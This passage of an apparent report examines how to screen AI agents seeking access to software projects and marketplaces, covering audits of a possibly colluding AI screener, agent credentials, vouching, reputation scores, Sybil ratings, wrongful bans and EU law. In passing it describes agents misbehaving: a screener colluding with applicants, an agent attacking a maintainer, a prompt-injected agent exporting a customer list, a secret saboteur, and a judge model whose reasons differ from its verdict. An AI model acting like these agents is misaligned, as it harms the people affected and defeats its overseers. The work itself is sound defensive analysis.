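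Human audits of real decisions don't have that weakness, because real collusion leaves a bad applicant among those admitted. The audits need to be random, because if people review only the cases that the screener flags, a colluding screener can leave its partners unflagged. If a marketplace admits 1,000 agents a month, ten of them through collusion, a random check of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a check of 300 has about a 97% chance. At half an hour each, 300 checks would take 150 hours a month, so a small marketplace might check every agent that will handle money and only a sample of the rest.

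The auditor also has to recognise the problem. At AISI, the human maintainer recognised it despite pressure from several invented people, but AISI warns that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. Auditors should form a view before they read the screener's explanation, which a colluding screener would write to reassure them. If there is too much material for people to read, as there was for Wijk and colleagues, auditors should at least read a random sample of the originals themselves and avoid using the model under suspicion to read the material for them.

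## Can identity checks or a track record replace the screener's judgement?

Instead of relying on an AI screener's reading of an application, a project's maintainers can check who the applicant acts for, whether somebody they already trust will recommend it, or how its past work turned out. Ordinary software can look up these answers, so a persuasive pull request description doesn't affect them. But somebody still has to decide whether the records are genuine and what they predict.

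### How an agent proves who it acts for

Suppose Maya, a developer, wants her agent to send code to a project under its own name. The agent needs a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key and uses it to sign each request, along with the time and the server's address. The server checks the signature with the public key. Someone who intercepts the request can't alter it, reuse it later, or use it on another site.

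Many agents use a simpler credential, an API key or *bearer token*, which the server accepts from anyone who presents it. NIST's *Back to the Future* points out that these tokens don't prove identity and that developers often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. A newer method ties each token to a private key, so a thief needs both.

The signature shows that the same key was used each time, but doesn't connect the key to Maya. For that, the agent needs a credential from an issuer that can identify her, such as her employer or a login service. The issuer signs a short statement that names Maya as the person delegating and the agent as the one acting. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) notes that a standard for this has existed since January 2020, but most agents don't use it yet.

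The credential can also set limits. Maya's might cover one project, allow only pull requests and expire in an hour. If her agent starts a second agent to write the tests, the second agent's credential should have the same limits or tighter ones. Darinor warns that nobody yet enforces such chains of delegation.

Maya must also be able to withdraw the credential. She can tell the issuer, but a server that checks only the signature will keep accepting the credential until it expires. That limits a thief to ten minutes if the credential lasts ten minutes, but with a ninety-day credential the server needs to check with the issuer at every request. Revocation can also fail through simple error, as it did at Cline, which deleted the wrong token and left active the one that somebody used eight days later.

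### The standards in late 2026

Companies can already do most of this for agents they run themselves, using established standards such as OAuth 2.0, the system behind many "log in with" buttons. It is harder with strangers' agents, because a platform has little control over how they identify themselves and may not be able to tell an agent from a person if the person has given the agent their password. The FIDO Alliance, which develops replacements for passwords, is looking at credentials that tie an agent to its user, but NIST describes that work as being at an early stage.

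Standards bodies are mostly adapting existing standards. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft of best practices that applies OAuth and related standards to agents. The July version (IETF, 2026) is also meant to help engineers find the gaps that need new work.

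NIST is at a similar stage. In February, Booth and colleagues were still asking how a company might identify its agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that their paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and NIST followed it in October with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). At least half a dozen other organisations are also working on AI standards. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) found less duplication between the IETF and the web's main standards body than one might expect. For now, a small project can't demand a credential that most honest applicants have no easy way to get.

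### One credential per person

Maya's credential is only as reliable as the issuer's check on Maya. If the issuer accepts any email address, one person can get a hundred credentials by using a hundred addresses.

*Proof of personhood* is an attempt to give each person only one credential. In 2024, Steven Adler and colleagues proposed a version that would not tell websites who the person is. An issuer, perhaps a government, would check that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. The person's device would then produce a different pseudonym for each website and reuse it on every visit. A forum could be sure that a pseudonym's owner had no second account there, but the forum and a shop couldn't work out that the same person used both. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, looks for duplicates by scanning people's irises.

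Identity checks for agents are attractive because they could let a platform count principals instead of accounts. A marketplace might let Maya run ten agents but give her only one vote on each seller.

However, the credential shows only that a person once obtained it. Maya can pass hers to an agent, and other people can sell or rent theirs. If a marketplace accepts credentials from three issuers that don't compare their lists, each person can get three votes. The check would also let in someone planting a backdoor, since they are a real person too.

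### What a verified name leaves open

Flanagan (2026) argues in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the identity of the software behind a request is a poor guide to whether a service should grant it. If the software has started a subagent to do part of the task, the software's name may not even show whether it or the subagent made the request.

A known agent may be under someone else's influence. Darinor gives the example of an agent that reads a web page with planted instructions and exports a company's customer list at two in the morning. If the agent uses an employee's token, the logs show that employee making an ordinary export. A credential naming both the employee and the agent would show investigators that the agent did it, but wouldn't stop the export if the agent had permission to make it.

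An agent with a valid credential may still be following bad instructions from its own principal. If MJ Rathbun had carried a credential naming its operator, its pull request and personality file would have been the same, and quite possibly so would its attack on Shambaugh. But Shambaugh would have known whom to contact, and the agent might not have run for another six days. The named operator might also have supervised it with more than five to ten words at a time. Identity checks are therefore useful for deterrence and responsibility, but they don't help a maintainer predict what an unfamiliar agent will do on its first day.

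Asking the principal to approve each action can't replace the screener's judgement either. NIST warns of *consent fatigue*, in which people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. Maya's approval of the fortieth request of the day is therefore weak evidence that she wanted the action.

Identification also reduces privacy for honest people. An agent's requests can reveal what somebody is trying to do as well as which sites they visit. Flanagan imagines a person who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If several services can link the agent's requests to that person, they can work out both the medical condition and the job search. The airline needs to know that the agent has authority to pay, but it doesn't need to know the person's reasons, or sometimes even their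 name.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, showed how little an account proves when verification is weak. It opened in late January 2026 and had over 1.5 million registered accounts within about two weeks. Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, reports that the security company Wiz traced them to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 accounts each. A post that many accounts agreed with could therefore have had the support of only a handful of people.

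Wiz also found that it could read about 1.5 million access tokens in Moltbook's database. With an agent's token, an attacker could post as that agent, delete its earlier posts or plant instructions for it. A good history on Moltbook was therefore weak evidence about whoever was using the account at the time. Moltbook has since secured the database.

The site tried to verify that its users were agents by requiring them to solve a puzzle before posting. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) explains that a person could also solve the puzzle, by hand or with a language model, and then post automatically through the agent's account. The researchers collected 228,684 posts from the first 17 days. Two spam campaigns produced thousands of these posts in short bursts, peaking at about 5,000 in one minute, more than a third of the site's daily average.

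10a Labs classified 18.28% of the posts as harmful, but most of these were in a category for manipulative rhetoric that the researchers say may be too broad. The figure of 1.48% for plainly malicious posts is firmer, because a security expert checked those posts for signs of an attack. They included attempts to steal passwords or get other agents to run commands.

Stronger identity checks would have helped Moltbook. If each agent had signed its posts with its own private key, there would have been no central store of tokens to steal. Counting people instead of agents would have given 17,000 participants rather than 1.5 million. Tran cites an assessment that found 506 prompt injection attacks in the first 72 hours, and researchers traced most of the injection activity they observed to one actor. With identity checks, the site could have banned that actor once instead of account by account.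 But the checks would not have caught an honest person's agent that obeyed one of those attacks, because it would still have had a valid signature and a real owner.

### Asking someone to vouch

A recommendation adds some human judgement. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, built Vouch to deal with the flood of poor AI-generated pull requests. Willison explains in *Vouch* that an existing contributor vouches for a newcomer with a GitHub comment or a typed command, and can also "denounce" somebody to block them. Automated jobs turn away anyone nobody has vouched for. Each project decides who may vouch and on what grounds.

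People who vouch for a newcomer through Vouch don't put down a deposit, and the software doesn't penalise them if the newcomer turns out badly, although their colleagues may remember. They do need to know enough about the newcomer to form an opinion, and that takes time. Suppose 50 strangers a month want to contribute to a project. A ten-minute exchange with each would take about eight hours, whereas reviewing one pull request from each at two hours apiece would take 100 hours. The project would still have to review code from the people it admits, but not from everyone else.

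On an open project, newcomers can introduce themselves with a small fix and be judged on it. With Vouch, they first have to get someone's attention, often with nothing to show except a message. A language model can write that message, so the voucher may end up judging the same kind of polished text that AI screeners tend to favour.

Vouching works best against people who won't make the effort to earn it. It would probably not have stopped the XZ attacker, who spent close to two years being helpful and would easily have found someone to vouch for them. The Fedora agent used an established contributor's account, and any Fedora maintainer might have vouched for that contributor.

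Attackers can also exploit vouching to get in, a problem John Douceur analysed in the 2002 paper that named the Sybil attack. If a system admits anyone whom *q* members vouch for, an attacker who controls *q* accounts can admit as many others as they like. If *q* = 1, a single bad admission is enough. A project can avoid this by letting only its maintainers vouch, but then they have to meet every newcomer themselves.

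### Scoring a track record

A *reputation system* scores applicants on their past conduct. One of the simplest is the beta reputation score, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002:

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

Here *good* and *bad* are the numbers of past jobs that went well and badly. An agent with nine good jobs and one bad one scores 10/12, or 0.83. The added 1 and 2 keep a short record from counting too much. With them, an agent with a single good job scores 0.67 rather than 1. They come from assuming that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely before any evidence. The score is then the chance that the next job goes well, provided the agent keeps behaving as it has so far.

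That proviso fails if the agent is strategic, and the counts fail if it can invent customers. These examples are invented:

| Agent | Good | Bad | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Reliable agent | 9 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Poor agent | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Poor agent under a new name | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Poor agent with 78 false good ratings | 80 | 8 | 0.90 |
| Agent that does 50 small jobs well, then steals from a large client | 50 | 1 | 0.96 |

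The poor agent doubles its score by starting again, and with enough false ratings it scores higher than the reliable agent. The thief's score falls only from 0.98 to 0.96, because the formula weights a theft the same as a late delivery.

Both of the poor agent's tricks depend on identities being easy to create. Douceur argued that without a central authority to check identities, one party can always pose as many, except under conditions that real networks don't meet. A system can require work from each identity, such as solving a computing puzzle, but an attacker with fifty times the computing power of the weakest honest member can solve fifty puzzles at once. If the system doesn't test everyone at the same time, the attacker can reuse the same machines to solve puzzles for many more identities.

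A marketplace can remove the advantage of switching to a new name by starting every newcomer, honest or not, with a reputation near zero. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick argued in 2001 that this distrust of newcomers is unavoidable when people can change names for free.

A single score also mixes up different kinds of work. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes a buyer who needs a security audit of a financial program that handles $10 million. One agent has done 500 debugging jobs, 92% of them successfully. Another has done 50 debugging jobs at 88% and 30 security audits at 85%, with experts checking the audits. By the beta formula, the first agent scores about 0.92 overall and the second about 0.86, so a buyer who relied on the score would pick the agent with little or no record in audits. The paper proposes a separate record for each type of task, with more weight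 on results that experts have checked. The paper doesn't test this design. Splitting each agent's record by task would also make more agents look like newcomers at any given task.

### What the ERC-8004 registers contain

The ERC-8004 registers let almost anyone rate almost any agent. Each agent in the identity register is a numbered token that links to a file describing its services. The owner can transfer the token, so an agent's name and ratings can pass to somebody else. A rating consists of the rater's address, the agent's number, a score and up to two free-text labels. A link to a file with proof of payment is optional. Only an agent's registered owner and operator are barred from rating it, and an owner can get round this rule by opening a second wallet.

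These are the main figures that Xiong and colleagues report for the period up to 13 May 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Raters flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
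| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal of flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Even the 3% to 15% figure probably overstates the share of working agents, because a declared service may not work. On Ethereum, 53% of registered agents had no link to a file.

The scores are hard to interpret. Some raters use a scale of 0 to 5, some use 0 to 100, and some record an agent's revenue in dollars in the same field. The register's built-in summary is a plain average, and there is almost no limit on the size of a score. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero. If the register accepted only scores from 0 to 100, an attacker would need more ratings to distort an average, but not many. The median agent rated on that kind of scale would need only one false top rating to reach an average of 90.

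The standard's designers foresaw some of this. They warn against averaging everyone's ratings and expect outside services to decide which raters to trust. Xiong and colleagues found that this layer of trusted raters does not yet exist. Those services would also have little evidence to use, since at least 98.7% of the ratings on each chain came with no proof of payment and no link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of raters had ever made the type of transfer that agents there normally use to pay each other.

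False ratings cost almost nothing. At the median price on Base, the 78 false ratings that the poor agent needed would cost about 21 cents, plus a little to set up the wallets. The median agent there had received only about 70 cents in payments, so there was not much to steal, but that was still about 259 times the price of one rating.

To find Sybils, the researchers traced where each rater's first funds came from and flagged raters with a common source. This is the weakest step in the study, because many unrelated people can receive their first funds from the same exchange, or from a platform that sets up wallets for its users. The researchers excluded funding by smart contracts, but exchanges often pay from ordinary accounts. The true Sybil shares may therefore be lower than 59% to 91%. However, raters in the largest groups also behaved alike, moving from agent to agent with the same scores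 and labels. On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 flagged accounts had left 96.3% of the ratings. Even if all 45 belonged to different people, that is a very small group to determine the reputations of 4,310 agents.

Removing the flagged ratings leaves about 6,000 agents on the three chains with any rating, out of more than 173,000 registered. Among agents that had both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, so a buyer can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount. Most buyers who consult the register will find either suspicious ratings or none, and will have to judge the seller some other way.

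### Knowing whom to distrust

Even an accurate record helps only if the reader acts on it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had groups of five AI agents negotiate 20 projects in a row, playing parts such as a company, a ministry and local communities. Each project had five issues to settle, and a deal needed four of the five votes within 15 rounds. One agent's secret goal was to make every negotiation fail. After each negotiation, the agents gave each other private trust scores and carried only these scores into the next.

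Reputation was much more likely to work in this study than on ERC-8004 because no agent could change its name or buy a rating. The researchers tried three ways of scoring: a version of the beta score in which old evidence gradually counts for less, a fixed set of criteria, and criteria the agent chose itself. In the study's main setting, the honest agents ranked the saboteur least trustworthy in 82.5% to 100% of their assessments by the fifth negotiation, depending on the model and scoring method.

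The table shows how often the agents reached a deal. The ranges cover the three ways of scoring. In the last column, the agents also received advice on how to use the scores when making proposals and voting.

| Model and group | No scores | Scores only | Scores and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 47.0–53.0% | 45.0–50.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 43.0–48.5% | 42.5–52.5% |
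| Grok 4.1 Fast, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 41.0–46.5% | 50.5–53.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 35.5–45.0% | 58.0–68.5% |

Scores alone never raised the rate significantly, although every project had a deal that the four honest agents could have passed without the saboteur. Sometimes an acceptable deal failed only because an honest agent voted against it, expecting it to fail anyway.

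Advice helped Grok a good deal. In the groups with one hard bargainer, Sarker and colleagues gave Grok agents the advice along with scores that other Grok agents had formed without it. This raised the rate by 25 percentage points on average, nearly the whole gain, so the advice helped mainly by showing the agents how to use the scores. The same advice with random scores produced no significant gain. Gemini formed more accurate scores than Grok but gained much less from them.

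Both models are well behind the current best, and newer ones may need less advice. Still, a marketplace that only adds a reputation score to its screener's instructions shouldn't assume the score will change the verdicts. It is safer to write down what the screener should do when the score is low, or to have ordinary software apply that rule.

The beta version separated the saboteur from the others mainly by raising the honest agents' scores to between 0.75 and 0.80. The saboteur gave the others little clear evidence against it, and its score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, about where a newcomer starts. That was enough to identify it in a fixed group of five, but in an open marketplace with thousands of new sellers, a careful saboteur would look like any other newcomer. When Gemini scored agents by fixed criteria instead, it often rated honest ones as untrustworthy merely for driving a hard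 bargain.

### Raising the price of a false record

A marketplace that can't stop false ratings can still make them expensive. The table shows what the poor agent's 78 ratings would cost under different rules. All the prices are invented except the fee on Base.

| Rule | Expected cost of 78 false ratings |
|---|---|
| Network fee only, as on Base | $0.21 |
| Paid job of $10 behind each rating, with a 5% marketplace fee | $39 |
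| Deposit of $5 per rater, with a one in five chance of losing it | $78 |
| One rating per verified person, at $20 to rent a credential | $1,560 |

The payment rule costs a dishonest seller less than it seems to, because the seller can hire itself. The $10 moves between its own wallets, and it loses only the marketplace's 50-cent fee. Without a fee, the rule would add almost nothing to the cost of a fake rating. The rule does exclude people who rate agents they have never dealt with, who could be most of the raters on ERC-8004. Xiong and colleagues suggest weighting each rating by the amount paid. To outweigh $10,000 of real business, a seller would then have to pay fees on about $10,000 of fake business.

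A deposit ties up more money, $390 in this example, but the attacker gets it back if nobody catches them. Honest raters get theirs back too, so the rule costs them little unless they can't spare the $5. Chishti and colleagues would also ask sellers for deposits, with larger ones from agents that have no record. This protects buyers but makes it harder for a poor newcomer to start.

Somebody also has to decide when a deposit is forfeited. A marketplace could use an evaluator agent, as some escrow systems do, but Mao and colleagues note that attackers can target it. If the evaluator is a language model, the marketplace is relying on an AI screener again, with the same exposure to prompt injection and shared errors, and that screener now controls the deposits. Chishti and colleagues recommend assigning verifiers at random so that a seller can't arrange to get a friendly one.

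No fixed price is high enough for every case. Spending $78 on ratings isn't worthwhile for a seller hoping to clean a few datasets, but it is for one that wants access to the payroll. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend that the cost of changing a score should grow with the value that depends on it. They would also limit how much any one funder's wallets can move a score, and replace the average with a median, which a single extreme rating can't pull to zero.

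Account age is harder to fake than ratings, so a marketplace could ignore raters whose accounts are less than a year old. This would delay an attacker who creates many new accounts, but it would delay every honest newcomer too. An attacker who plans ahead could still create a hundred accounts and wait, since they age as quickly as one and an agent can keep them all mildly active with little effort. Reducing the weight of old evidence makes a stored-up reputation less valuable. The negotiation study reduced it by 10% per round, so a good deed counted for about an eighth of its original weight after 20 rounds.

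Someone who steals an account gets its track record without having to build one. The account behind the Fedora patches had been active for ten years, and if Giovannini's explanation is right, whoever ran the agent gained that history with one set of stolen credentials.

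## Who is wrongly refused, and who answers for the decision?

Fedora was right to revoke the privileges of the account behind the Anaconda patches. But if Nathan Giovannini's explanation is true, Fedora also took access from a contributor who had done nothing wrong. Few people would object to that in an emergency. Other honest applicants lose access with much less justification, and they usually have no say in how strict the screener is.

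### Why newcomers are easy to refuse

Suppose that admitting an attacker would cost a project 1,000 hours of repairs, while refusing an honest contributor would cost it one hour of useful work. If *p* is the chance that an applicant is malicious, the project minimises its own expected losses by refusing whenever

p × 1,000 > (1 − p) × 1

That means refusing anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of being malicious. If 2% of applicants are malicious, the project should refuse every newcomer it knows nothing about. But if a refusal also wastes 30 hours of an honest applicant's time, counting those hours raises the threshold to 31/1,031, or about 3%, and the project should admit these newcomers.

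These numbers are invented, but an attack does mostly harm the project, while a wrongful refusal mostly harms the applicant, who also loses the chance to build the record that would have lowered *p*. Newcomers can still gain access under Vouch, but they have to find a sponsor first.

People who act through agents have a different problem. Someone who finds typing painful might have an agent fill in forms, and a freelancer might have one bid for jobs overnight. A bot detector would correctly flag that a program is using the account, but it would be a mistake to treat that as proof of fraud.

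### Mistaken bans and successful appeals

The best figures on wrongful decisions come from social platforms and mostly concern people who already had accounts. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that EU users appealed 165 million moderation decisions in two years and that platforms reversed 30% of them. That total covers removed posts as well as suspended accounts. On Tumblr, 42% of EU users' appeals succeeded in the second half of 2025, or 47% excluding duplicates, according to its owner, Automattic.

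The share of appeals that succeed (the reversal rate) differs from the share of legitimate users who are wrongly banned (the false positive rate). Suppose a platform bans 10,000 accounts, 1,000 of the owners appeal, and 400 win. Then 4% of the bans were wrong if everyone else deserved theirs, but 40% were wrong if the people who didn't appeal were wronged just as often as those who did. On a platform with ten million legitimate users, even 4,000 wrongful bans would be a false positive rate of only 0.04%, so a very accurate screener can still harm thousands of people.

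A wrongful refusal can do serious harm. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that more than 500 people contacted the broadcaster in 2025 about losing Instagram or Facebook accounts. Many said that Meta, which owns both platforms, had wrongly accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual abuse. In March 2026, Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal, learned that Meta had flagged her accounts, which had nearly a million followers, for deletion over alleged fraud. The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026) reports that the ban was a mistake and that an automated system then rejected her appeal.

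Meta says its AI now makes fewer mistakes than people do. Even with a lower error rate, the AI could wrongly ban more people if it makes many more decisions. For example, a human team that gets 2% of 10,000 cases wrong makes 200 mistakes, while an AI that gets 1% of a million cases wrong makes 10,000.

Independent review often fails for lack of evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms, overturned the platform in more than three-quarters of its early decisions, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. But that figure includes cases the user won by default because the platform sent no content to review. Platforms still don't supply that content in the "vast majority" of disputes over suspended accounts, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026).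 The user may win such a case without anyone learning whether the suspension was justified.

### Writing that resembles a machine's

A project that wants to keep out AI-written submissions might use a text detector, which estimates whether a model wrote something. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which detectors labelled more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. When the researchers had ChatGPT improve the non-native writers' vocabulary, the detectors wrongly flagged far fewer of the essays, so an honest contributor could avoid a false accusation by having a model edit their writing.

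Newer detectors still have this problem. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a test in which sixteen detectors were more likely to flag essays by learners of English. It also cites a 2025 audit of four detectors on 1,992 passages of everyday writing, in which openly available detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text as machine-written. When the auditors capped the false positive rate at 0.5%, only one commercial detector still worked.

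The detection company Turnitin found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Many pull request descriptions are shorter than that, so the finding gives software projects little reassurance. The same paper notes that people and detectors may also mistake autistic people's writing for AI, though the evidence so far is anecdotal.

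*Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, which studies Russian text, suggests that part of the gap between groups may come from the conditions in which people write. Anyone who writes formally and follows a rigid template may look more like a machine. If so, a project like AutoGPT, which requires a template, would make its honest contributors harder to tell from bots. People can do much better than most detectors, as five annotators who used language models daily did when they made one mistake on 300 English articles. But even a perfect detector would show only whether a person or an AI wrote the text, and an honest person may have good reasons to write with AI.

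### Automated decisions under the GDPR

In the EU, someone refused by an AI screener may have a right to challenge the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a decision about an individual rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects or affects the person to a similarly significant degree (Verfassungsblog, 2023). An automatic refusal of a loan or a job application can qualify. The rejection of one pull request probably wouldn't, but a ban from the marketplace where someone earns a living might.

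The article allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when the law authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud prevention and the security of a service as purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions. To use that exception, a platform needs a law that authorises its decisions, and calling its screener a security measure isn't enough.

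Many screeners only produce a score, and someone else decides what to do with it. The EU's Court of Justice considered this arrangement in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), which concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for the data behind it, the agency gave her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the decisions.

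The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not have to explain the decision because it hadn't made it, and the lender couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU closed the gap by ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, an analysis by the law firm Bristows, notes that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person doesn't invoke it.

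A company that sells trust scores for marketplace sellers could therefore be responsible for refusals based on them. Having an employee click "refuse" on every low score would be a weak defence, because the marketplace would still rely strongly on the score. In the US case *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleged that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. The judge took a comparable step in 2024 by letting him pursue the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, but did not decide whether it had discriminated.

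A later CJEU case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), concerned an Austrian phone company that had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court said the company's explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" clearly enough for the customer to challenge the result. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, but saying how different data would have changed the outcome may help.

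The reasons an LLM judge writes may not be what produced its verdict. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, sometimes gave a label that conflicted with its own assessment. The operator can get better evidence by rerunning the screening with one fact changed. If a two-year-old account passes and an otherwise identical two-week-old account fails, age made the difference. The operator should repeat each run several times, since the verdict may also vary by chance.

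The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus package. The member states' governments resisted, and the Council of the EU's May 2026 draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restores the wording that gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. The governments agreed their negotiating position in October, but Parliament had yet to settle its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a draft from Parliament's committees largely kept the safeguards. The existing article applies until the institutions agree.

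### Reasons and complaints under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers more of platforms' everyday decisions, including those without a significant effect. Article 17 requires a hosting service to give reasons when it removes a user's content or suspends an account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms. The service must also tell the user how to seek redress, as the DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* explains. Users can complain to the platform, sue, or go to an out-of-court body, whose decisions are not binding.

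Article 20 of the DSA requires online platforms, except small ones, to accept complaints free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, and the platform may not decide complaints solely by automated means. An AI screener can therefore make the first decision, but a complaint about that decision can't be left to AI alone. The rejection of Hanson's appeal would be hard to reconcile with this rule if no person supervised it. Such failures may be common. KPMG reports that Article 20 was among the duties with the most negative opinions in audits of platforms' compliance with the DSA.

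These duties leave gaps for applicants. Article 17 concerns people who already use a service, so it is unclear how much it helps someone a platform turns away at registration. It also doesn't obviously cover a volunteer who rejects a pull request, since GitHub, not the volunteer, provides the hosting. The Digital Omnibus draft would not amend the DSA.

### When the refused applicant is an agent

An agent has no rights under either law, but its principal may have some. Suppose a marketplace's screener refuses an agent that belongs to Maya, the developer in the earlier example. If the refusal is based on her payment history, and she earns her living on the marketplace, she has a plausible claim under Article 22. If the agent is refused for writing bad code, the refusal is harder to call a decision about Maya.

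Article 22 protects only individuals, so a company can't use it. But the DSA's duties extend to companies that use a platform, and a 2019 EU regulation requires platforms to give reasons when they suspend businesses that sell to consumers through them. The Commission wanted to repeal most of that regulation, but the Council's May draft keeps its rules on suspensions and complaints.

An anonymous principal gets much less protection, because a platform can't send reasons to someone it can't reach, and Article 17 doesn't require it to. This gives honest principals a reason to have their agents carry a credential that names them. Platforms should send the reasons to the principal as well as the agent, because the agent might not pass them on. The Fedora agent answered objections by generating more arguments, and a refused agent might do the same without its principal ever hearing of the refusal.

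### Explaining a refusal without teaching the attacker

Giving reasons for a refusal helps dishonest applicants too. Suppose a screener admits a seller only if ten yes-or-no facts about it all have the right value. An attacker who learns only that an application failed may need up to 1,024 attempts. If each refusal names one fact that was wrong, eleven attempts are enough. Real attackers can guess some of the rules, such as a preference for older accounts, so the difference would be smaller in practice.

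One compromise is to give *partial reasons*. A project might tell a contributor that their change sends data to an outside address, without listing the other patterns it looks for. This works well when the problem is in the submission, because an honest person can fix or explain it. It works badly when someone is refused because their account resembles others in a suspected campaign. If the only reason they get is "coordinated behaviour", they have almost nothing specific to respond to. The TeleTwin experiments showed that channels can easily face this accusation merely for relaying the same news agencies.

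A platform can also show the full rule to someone other than the applicant. In the Austrian case, the CJEU said that a company claiming trade secrets must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs how much the customer may see. The ruling doesn't extend this to security rules, but an appeal reviewer could similarly see the evidence and the full rule, while the applicant gets a shorter explanation. That would require platforms to supply the evidence, which they often don't do for suspended accounts.

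A platform could instead make a second attempt costly. Suppose each appeal requires a $10 deposit, which the applicant gets back if they win, and a human reviewer accepts 90% of honest appeals and 10% of attackers' appeals. An honest applicant loses $1 on average. An attacker who keeps appealing fails about nine times before succeeding and loses about $90.

In the EU, the law restricts such deposits. Complaints under Article 20 of the DSA are free, and so are requests under Article 22 of the GDPR unless they are clearly unfounded or excessive. A platform could instead charge for a new application or make repeated appeals take longer. Platforms can also suspend people who abuse the complaints system. Maynard analysed their reports for the second half of 2025 and found that they suspended far more people for junk appeals than for junk reports. About four in ten complaints in those reports succeeded,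 so a platform that punishes failed appeals too readily would deter many people with a good case.

### When the screener admits an attacker

Victims often can't find the attacker, the obvious person to hold liable, so they are more likely to pursue the organisation that let the attacker in. In the Cline case, for example, nobody has publicly identified the thief.

The CJEU considered a compensation claim in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), after hackers stole personal data from Bulgaria's tax agency. It ruled that the theft did not by itself prove that the agency's security was inadequate. But the agency had to show that its precautions were appropriate, and couldn't avoid paying compensation merely because outsiders had committed the crime. A marketplace whose AI screener admitted a data thief would probably face the same test. It would have to show that it had measured how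 often the screener missed harmful agents and had limited what a newly admitted agent could reach, and a low false alarm rate wouldn't help it much.

That ruling covers only personal data. For a backdoor in an open-source library, the licence matters more. The widely used MIT licence provides software "as is" and disclaims the authors' liability. A company that installs a library under that licence would therefore usually struggle to recover its losses from the volunteers who merged the code, whether a person or an AI had reviewed it.

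The screener's vendor may also escape most of the cost. The SCHUFA ruling can make a vendor answerable for scores that shut people out, but not for losses caused by attackers it missed. The Council's May draft would require suppliers that process personal data for a client to build data protection into their services, while the client stays responsible for the purpose and means of the processing. Liability for other losses usually depends on the contract, and software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees. A marketplace that pays $10,000 a year for a screener and loses $1 million to an attacker might recover 1% of the loss.

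A marketplace could negotiate a higher cap, but it should check which mistakes the cap covers. If a vendor has to pay for every attacker it misses but nothing for the honest applicants it turns away, it has a strong reason to flag more honest applicants.

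## How should the decision be divided between AI, fixed rules and people?

An AI screener that flags too many honest applicants or misses attackers does less harm if it can't reject or admit anyone by itself. People who build and defend open-source software disagree about how much of the decision it should make.

### Three positions

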